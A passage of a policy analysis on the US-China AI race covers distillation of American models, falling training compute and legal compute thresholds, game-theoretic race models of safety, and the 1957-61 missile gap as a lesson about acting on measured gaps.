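The best evidence would come from cutting developers off from the models they distill and watching their progress. Something like this began in autumn 2026. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. The Business Times linked a delay to Z.ai's next flagship model partly to such safeguards. This is the most direct evidence that a Chinese developer depends on American models, but it comes from one anonymous source, who didn't say how much of the delay the safeguards caused.

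Z.ai also had some technical ability of its own. In late November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

### If copying keeps the gap small

If distillation explains much of the narrow gap, the American case for racing is weaker, because more spending at the frontier also helps the follower. The follower can train on the outputs of each better model that American companies sell. The United States would still gain from models it keeps private and from its larger stock of chips, but its lead in public models would grow much less than its spending. David Sacks's complaint that regulation is how America loses the race would also overlook the main cause of the narrow gap.

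If distillation explains the narrow gap, the gap is no longer evidence that chip controls failed. Anthropic makes this argument and adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. But the controls would also achieve less on their own, because a company short of chips could benefit from another company's compute by distilling its model. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop completely and that restricting chips would have a greater effect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill in April that would allow sanctions on distillers, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. As of mid-October, the government had not used its main trade blacklist against any company for distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

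Advocates of restraint would gain the most, because a slower leader would slow the follower too. In the formula for the leader's remaining lead, the leader can delay for longer when the follower depends on it heavily. But the follower would slow down late, because a Chinese developer eight months behind can still learn from everything American companies released in those eight months, even if they release nothing new. It runs out of better models to learn from only when it has caught up, and would then have to continue with far less compute. Distillation therefore makes it easier to catch up than to overtake, and a long American pause could still use up most of the lead.

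Overtaking is harder but possible. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. A Chinese student model could likewise pass an American teacher model that had stopped improving. Chinese companies could also learn from each other's open-weight models, which American safeguards don't protect.

The dependence would also matter outside the United States. Chinese officials could not take a narrow gap as proof of the self-reliance Xi Jinping has asked for. European buyers who see Chinese open-weight models as insurance against losing access to American ones would be less protected than they think, because American decisions would affect the quality of both.

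### If copying matters little

If Beren is right, most of these conclusions fail. A small gap then means that Chinese companies can build nearly equal models themselves, and blocking distillation would delay them little. More American spending could widen the lead without also improving Chinese models. A pause longer than the lead would let China move ahead. Supporters of chip controls would lose one explanation for why a large advantage in compute has produced such a small lead, and would have to rely more heavily on smuggled and rented chips to explain it.

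Some dependence would remain even then, because followers also copy ideas. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less compute. No safeguard on Claude can prevent this, because much of the benefit comes from knowing that a method works. But leaders also learn from followers, and Epoch AI doubts that shared ideas help followers much more than leaders. It found that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little need to do if they could just copy.

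The evidence best supports a position between the two cases. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers a meaningful amount of compute and time, especially when they enter a new field, but they do most of the difficult work themselves. Advocates of a slowdown therefore shouldn't count on the follower slowing much in the first months, and advocates of racing shouldn't assume that banning distillation would restore a lead of years.

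The models of 2027 could narrow this down, although Anthropic's safeguards and the November chip rule came so close together that either could explain a longer lag. Comparing Chinese companies would help. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cutoff would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have valuable data of their own. Alibaba is one of those large companies, and Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to it than to anyone else. If Alibaba keeps pace without Claude's answers while Moonshot and Z.ai fall behind, then Alibaba evidently needed those answers less than the number of exchanges suggests.

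## What falling costs mean for rules based on training compute

Distillation lets a developer reach a given ability with less computing power than the leader needed. Better training methods do the same for all developers, including those that don't use distillation. This is a problem for laws that apply only above a compute threshold, because the best model a developer can train below the threshold improves every year.

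People who cite the falling cost of AI often don't say which cost they mean. The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen very quickly. The compute needed to train a model to that ability has fallen too, but more slowly. The cost of training frontier models has risen.

### Three cost trends

Researchers measure the price of using AI by picking a score on a test and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Lehane, of OpenAI, put the fall at about tenfold a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses a figure of 280-fold over two years, or almost 17-fold a year. The rate depends on the test and the score, and a single model can have several prices. DeepSeek charges more than OpenAI for new input to a model of similar ability, but CAISI's price list shows it charges only a fifth as much for input its system has recently processed.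 An agent that keeps rereading the same files would benefit much more from DeepSeek's prices than one that keeps opening new documents.

Prices also reflect competition, better chips and profit margins, so a price cut isn't good evidence that training has become cheaper. The relevant trend for compute thresholds is the change in how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability.

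Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made the most useful recent estimate. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind Epoch AI's index. They then related a model's ability *C* to its training compute *F*, using natural logarithms:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of *k* is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same methods and data to train the different sizes of model within each family. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better methods raised ability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

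The plausible range runs from no gain to 50-fold, mainly because the three families give different values of *k*. Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 about twentyfold, a result that Ho and colleagues distrusted. They also had to assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to check.

Older estimates are lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that training costs for popular tasks were falling faster than Moore's Law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips. According to a later summary of that work, efficiency doubled every 16 months, or rose 1.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used threefold a year and projected a total gain of about 27-fold by the end of 2026, whereas three years at sixfold a year would give 216-fold. The older figures come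 from narrower tasks, such as recognising images and predicting text, so they may miss some of what makes recent models more capable.

Meanwhile, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. These figures imply that the cost of a frontier run has roughly tripled each year.

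| Quantity | Yearly change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of using a model of fixed ability | falls about 10- to 17-fold | list prices and test scores |
| Compute to train a model of fixed ability | falls about 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | test scores and training compute |
| Money to train a model of fixed ability | falls about 8-fold | the 6-fold gain and cheaper computing |
| Money to train a frontier model | rises about 3-fold | larger runs and cheaper computing |

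Frontier training costs rise because, as Amodei argued, developers spend their efficiency savings on better models. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the frontier advanced by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have advanced it by about 0.3. If the central estimate is right, a law that froze the size of training runs would have slowed this progress by a little less than half.

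### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known number in this debate is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's report noted, and also salaries and the purchase of hardware. The 2,048 chips used for the run would have cost about $41 million to buy at $20,000 each, roughly the price that Amodei's figures imply.

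The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what another company would pay to repeat the run if it already knew exactly what to do, but not of what it costs to develop a model like V3. Many people compared it with the total budgets of American companies, which include the costs that DeepSeek left out of its figure.

For a regulator, the number of operations matters more than the dollars. A standard estimate is:

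operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training method works out how to adjust the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

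The chip hours support this result. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip hours, so each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations a second. That is around a third of an H800's top speed at 16-bit precision, which is plausible for a large run.

DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's stricter duties, and about a thirtieth of the usual American threshold. Yet Amodei considered it only seven to ten months behind American models.

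### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Notify the government, share safety test results, report on security | Revoked in January 2025 |
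| California's SB 1047 | 10^26, and a training cost above $100 million | Safety plan and the ability to shut the model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report serious incidents, with extra duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler mention that Chinese scholars considered something similar in an early draft of a Chinese AI law, which made training compute one criterion for "critical AI", a category with stricter safety and security duties.

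If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor *g* each year, it falls tenfold in 12 × ln 10 / ln *g* months. The result depends heavily on *g*:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | about 4½ years |
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months |

California adopted SB 53 at the end of September 2025. At the sixfold rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to reach then will take 10^25 by about the start of 2027. To cover the same abilities as President Biden's order did in October 2023, a law would now need a threshold of about 4 × 10^23 operations, or about 3 × 10^24 if the yearly gain is threefold. Even the higher figure is slightly below what DeepSeek used for V3, a model no longer considered close to the frontier.

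Whether a threshold should fall that far depends on its purpose. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if better models exist, so a threshold meant to guard against that danger should fall as the compute needed for that ability falls. A threshold meant to give governments early warning of new abilities should stay near the frontier, where unexpected abilities appear. Much of the disagreement over where to set the threshold is about which of these aims matters more.

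A fixed threshold could also cover too many models, because more companies can afford large training runs each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations and 81 would exceed 10^26. Regulators might struggle to supervise so many models, some of which would be ordinary by then. The same threshold can still miss small, capable models.

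### The case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, made the leading academic case against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One reason they may fail is that distillation can produce a capable model that stays under the threshold.

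Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, but improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, according to studies that Heim and Koessler cite. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26.

Developers and users can also shift computation to after training. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt at a task independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. The extra computation doesn't count toward a training threshold. This matters most for tasks where success is easy to recognise, such as hacking, where an attacker knows at once whether an attack has worked.

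Governor Gavin Newsom made a more political version of this case when he vetoed SB 1047. He objected that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two decisions are partly consistent, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report, so a badly placed threshold does less harm than it would in a law with heavy duties. But the threshold still leaves out the small models he was worried about.

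### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude measure of ability and an even cruder measure of risk. They defend it as a first filter that regulators can use to identify models that deserve a closer look. They argue that tests of the model itself should then be the main basis for deciding what a developer must do about its risks.

Training compute is a useful measure for deciding which models a rule covers. A company can calculate it at little expense and estimate it before training begins, whereas it can't test a model until the model exists. The owner of the data centre can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so rules based on it mostly don't affect small companies.

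Regulators could combine compute with other measures, such as the number of users, and update the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler see better training methods as a reason to lower the threshold. They see reason to raise it if models just above it prove harmless or society learns to defend itself against them. They also think Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for.

Using a compute threshold to select models for closer review is a good answer to the objection that compute doesn't measure risk precisely, because a filter needn't be precise. It is less convincing for small models, because a dangerous model below the threshold would not get that review. Heim and Koessler expected better methods to weaken the link between compute and ability gradually, but a tenfold change in 15 months is faster than most legislatures can amend a law.

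The defence therefore depends on who can update the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and can apply the stricter duties to a model below it. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised the bill as rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model and only Congress could strengthen the rules.

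Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, since fine-tuning was then a small share of the total. Developers have since shifted much more of their compute to reinforcement learning, so the EU's and California's broader definitions, which include compute used to improve a model after pretraining, now look better.

A more ambitious fix would be to base the rules on "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the training methods. This would keep up with progress in principle, but researchers can't agree on whether methods improve threefold or twentyfold a year, and a company could dispute any adjustment a regulator made.

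### Frontier models below the American threshold

Critics of compute thresholds got their best evidence so far on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many had taken far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, he also thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

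Most recent Claude models were trained with at most a tenth of the compute commonly assumed for frontier models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would lead to slightly more than 10^27, the figure EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives for leading models.

But "most" allows exceptions, and Anthropic did not list the models. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If so, SB 53 covers those models but not necessarily the cheaper ones that many customers use. Kaplan also did not say that any model used less than 10^25, so the EU's threshold may still cover them all.

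Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, because it had been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June. But the company would be subject to that threshold itself, and it seems unlikely to have invented a disclosure which suggests that some of its own models escape the main American laws.

The count also leaves out the many experiments that came before the run, though it covers reinforcement learning, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A company's total compute may therefore remain a good guide to its position even if the size of its largest run no longer is.

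At the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 81 million chip hours, or about half a year on the 20,000 chips mentioned in the minutes of Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting. DeepSeek could complete one run of that size, but it would have no chips left for the experiments that make such a run worthwhile.

Kaplan's statement is worse news for international agreements than for domestic law. backslashN pointed out that many proposed agreements rely on inspectors watching every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. As training methods and chips improve, smaller groups can train one, so inspectors have to watch more groups.

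### What follows from cheaper training

Opponents of regulation can argue that rules on large developers won't work for long. If thousands of companies will soon be able to train a model that only a few can train today, restricting those few achieves little and slows them down. David Sacks makes a narrower argument. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". As training runs grow, ordinary start-ups would cross the 10^25 threshold and come under the rules.

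Even if rules based on training compute don't hold, the delay before other developers catch up is valuable. Suppose a leading company reaches a dangerous ability with 10^26 operations. A developer limited to the compute DeepSeek used for V3 would need about 23 months to match it at the sixfold rate, or about 37 months at the threefold rate. Distillation could shorten either delay. Testing the leader's model would still give everyone else perhaps two years' warning, which is a reason to require the tests.

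Sacks's objection is a reason to add a test of company size, as Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) does. The framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up below both dollar thresholds would be exempt, however large its model. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, discussed a revenue cutoff of about $100 million.

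Revenue and research spending are easy to audit, and better training methods don't make them obsolete as measures. They also reflect experiments, which a compute count for a single training run leaves out. But a test based on developer size misses a small developer with a dangerous model. And because Anthropic requires both the size and compute tests to be met, V3 would have been exempt on compute alone.

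A threshold based on ability would directly cover small developers whose models are capable enough. Anthropic expects to need one eventually, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company wants the criteria reviewed at least once a year. But somebody has to test a model to learn whether the law applies to it. Testing every model would be expensive, and a developer could make its model look weaker than it is. Compute and company size are still useful for deciding whom to test first, and regulators could have the power to add any smaller model that does unexpectedly well.

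Cheaper training is also a reason to act quickly, though people disagree about what to do. Supporters of racing can argue that American companies should build the strongest systems quickly and use them to find and fix software flaws before attackers can afford similar models. Supporters of restraint can argue that governments should reach an agreement while dangerous training runs still need data centres that inspectors can find. Both plans depend on acting before dangerous models become cheap enough for many others to train, and neither side can be sure whether that is closer to two years away or three. Investing in defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks, which Anthropic's framework also proposes, would be worthwhile in either case, because those defences would still work once the ability to train dangerous models had spread.

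## What race models and the missile gap show about acting on a measured gap

The rule for deciding when a delay is worthwhile left out how each side reacts to what it learns about the other. In a real race, a published gap can change how careful both sides are. Several researchers have modelled this, and the United States experienced it between 1957 and 1961, when its estimate of Soviet missile strength was badly wrong.

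### How the size of a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

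The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

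*s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ* is larger than *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.05, but winning would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win, which is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05. A lead of 0.6 would raise the leader's safety to 0.75 and cut the risk to 25 percent. This supports Anthropic's claim that a large lead leaves room for safety.

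But enmity matters as much as the lead. Suppose chip controls widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also anger the follower, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.375.

In the model, a company's caution depends on its lead over its nearest rival. On Arena in March 2026, Anthropic's nearest rival was OpenAI, not a Chinese company. In the model, then, a longer lead over China would not make Anthropic more careful while OpenAI stayed that close. Anthropic may mind losing to OpenAI less than losing to a Chinese company, which would make it more careful, but a law binding both American companies would help more.

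### When knowing the gap adds danger

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, their formulas give the following results.

| What each team knows | Safety level it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | The leader's equals its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

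Both nonzero risks fall as capability becomes more important relative to cutting corners, but the risk falls much faster when teams know only their own capability. With *μ* = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent in that case and 9.7 percent when teams know everyone's capability.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, because it is probably behind. Weak teams seldom win, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak. With *μ* = 10, that means both have a capability below 2, which happens 4 percent of the time. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is within one unit, however strong both are, and that happens 19 percent of the time.

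Public knowledge is sometimes safer, even in this model. If *e* and *μ* are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when they are private. More teams make a public race more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent.

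### Luck, loser's risks and frustrated followers

The original model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. If one state's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small advantage wins. An advantage of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 percent when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of the original model.

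When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, so both sides take more care. Publishing capabilities then reduces the danger on balance, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. But publishing increases the danger when small advantages are decisive, since states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge became the more dangerous condition once *m* passed about 6, the level at which an advantage of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time.

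They also considered races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then bears the whole burden of its own precautions but shares control over the outcome with its rival, so both take fewer precautions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines states that can deploy a technology early or wait until they know how to make it safer. If enmity is moderate or the follower is not very capable, the follower holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version while it is behind, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. This suggests that chip controls could be dangerous if they leave China behind and hostile but still able to compete.

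*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this idea some support. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also based their choices on what their opponent had just done, so carelessness can spread from one side to the other. A laboratory game can't show how governments would behave when the possible disaster is real.

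None of these results shows whether a government that hopes for an agreement should publish what it knows. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster, and found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Rivals may therefore need to know each other's capabilities to slow down together, even though the same knowledge makes them reckless in a close race.

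The size of the gap can also determine whether a deal is possible. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that needs no outside enforcer, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Amodei's plan for China is closer to the reverse, since he would withhold chips first and ask for restraint later.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

The effect of publishing capabilities depends heavily on how decisive the AI race is. So far, a small lead has not been very decisive. Kimi K3 dropped from third place to ninth in two months, and companies that fell behind kept selling their models and often caught up. If that continues, publishing capabilities probably makes the race safer.

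Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as progress becomes faster and more predictable. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government then greatly increased its spending. It later held the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

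AI could follow a similar course. Developers can already predict much of what extra compute will achieve, and a company whose models build their own successors might turn a lead of weeks into one nobody can overcome. Public scores that do little harm today would then become dangerous just when governments most wanted to see them. But the fast progress Amodei described does not by itself make the race decisive, because followers may also speed up.

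AI also lies between the public and private cases. Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders know little about unreleased models or how much safety work a company has skipped. The race models treat safety as a known quantity, but developers disagree about how likely a disaster is and which precautions would prevent it. A company that thinks the danger is small may skip precautions even with a long lead.

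The race models' assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster fits AI poorly. K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but it still took over a simulated company network in one test. The race models also leave out distillation, which lets followers learn from leaders.

A government therefore can't use the formulas to work out how many months of lead are safe. Under them, the same measured gap could justify opposite decisions about secrecy, depending on enmity and decisiveness, which nobody has measured.

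### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. In November, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme, according to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of essays and documents. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas ICBMs by 1961.

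There was no solid evidence for the 500. In a chapter of the collection, the journalist Fred Kaplan explains that the agencies had earlier forecast about 500 Soviet long-range bombers. They assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to destroy a long list of American targets and would need about that many planes. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force analysts in effect applied the same number to missiles.

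By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Convair, which made the Atlas missile, thought that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. The low count could have meant that the Soviet programme was small, but Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair's president, concluded that the CIA was missing tests. Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to run for president, took Lanphier to see CIA director Allen Dulles, but a search for the extra tests found none.

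The agencies revised their forecast in February 1960, this time counting missiles on launchers. The CIA later compared the forecast with the actual number of Soviet launchers.

| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecasts tended to follow the forecasters' interests. That August the Air Force, which would operate the American missiles built in response, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. Dulles preferred 400. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, predicted 200. Their forecast was the closest, though still more than twice the real number, but that does not show that they were less biased.

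Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. President Dwight Eisenhower was harder to alarm than most. He had asked an aide to find out why the Soviet bombers forecast earlier had not appeared, and learned how many assumptions had gone into that forecast.

The dispute in Congress was about what an estimate should measure. In January 1960 the defence secretary said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a hearing with Dulles a week later, wanted to know why the measure had changed. The distinction still matters in AI, where an estimate of how much compute China could concentrate in one company is different from a forecast that it will do so.

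John F. Kennedy used the gap in his presidential campaign, warning that "we are gambling with our survival", as Reeves recalls in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. Dulles had given him a detailed briefing in July 1960 that covered the gap, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. But Dulles can't have told him then that the gap was a fiction, because the CIA itself was still forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles. Kennedy had a reasonable defence for acting on an uncertain estimate, which was that in an age of uncertainty he wanted to "err on the side of security", as quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

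### The count, and the build-up that followed

In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. As the coverage grew, analysts found that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told the CIA and the British that Khrushchev was bluffing.

Politicians had begun to retreat before the count was firm. On his 17th day as president, Kennedy read in The New York Times that his own defence study had found no evidence of a missile gap. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters so the evening before. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* treated the episode as the new administration's first embarrassment.

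That September the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian later published. They now put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, although the Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in mid-1961. Better evidence about current forces also made the agencies' forecasting much more accurate. They predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

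The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961 and the Soviet Union had four, so the gap was in America's favour. But Kennedy had already ordered "prompt action to accelerate our entire missile program", as the U.S. Naval Institute (1961) recorded, and McNamara planned to speed up the submarine-launched Polaris missile by nine to ten months. The build-up continued after the estimates were corrected, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs.

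The false estimate wasn't the only cause of the American buildup. Eisenhower's administration had begun the main missile programmes, and the Soviet force did grow, though much later than forecast. But American leaders learned within a year that they were ahead and kept building for several more. A programme started in response to an alarming estimate can continue after the estimate is corrected, because by then manufacturers, military services and politicians have their own reasons to keep it going.

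Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Soviet secrecy about the missile gap backfired, and that a credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. Khrushchev hoped that an apparent Soviet lead would persuade the United States to give up the race and accept his demands. Because he hid the real numbers, American planners assumed they were behind and hurried to catch up. But the real numbers would have revealed Soviet weakness, so Khrushchev had an obvious reason not to publish them.

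### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A gap between released models could hardly be as fictional as the missile gap was. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own tests, whereas no American in the 1950s had seen a Soviet ICBM. The main forecast of how many the Soviets would have in mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. For the best-known Chinese models of 2026, the broad estimates of the gap ranged from about four to nine months, and all of them put the same side ahead.

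Other numbers in the AI debate are more like the missile forecasts. The two available figures for DeepSeek's chips differ by a factor of 2.5, and unreleased models are even harder to count. Forecasters who guess at a rival's hidden chips and assume what its leaders want are using much the same method that produced the 1957 forecast of 500 missiles.

Racing could also make good measurements rarer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing would promote secrecy. If governments treated their best models as military secrets, public tests would cover only older models.

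The consequences of a mistake would differ too. Overestimating a rival's missiles leaves a country with weapons that have no use except to threaten the rival. If it overestimates the rival's AI, it may build too many data centres, but businesses and scientists can use those. Better American models can also help Chinese developers through distillation, whereas American missiles didn't help Soviet engineers build their own.

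### Whether talk of a race creates one

The political scientist Robert Jervis described two kinds of rivalry in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In a spiral, both states mainly want to be safe, but each sees the other's arming as a threat and arms in response, so toughness makes both less secure. In the deterrence model, one state wants to gain at the other's expense and looks for weakness, so restraint invites it to take advantage.

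A policy that works in one case does harm in the other, and the two cases are hard to tell apart. A frightened China and an ambitious China would both buy chips, train larger models and try to depend less on American suppliers. The size of the gap doesn't reveal the motive, because a follower could be trying to catch up out of fear or ambition.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of a spiral in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race could create insecurity and make cooperation harder even if no race was under way, and that a real race would add pressure to cut corners on safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and that American talk of one could help to bring it about. This could happen because, as *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*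 argues, what one country considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another.

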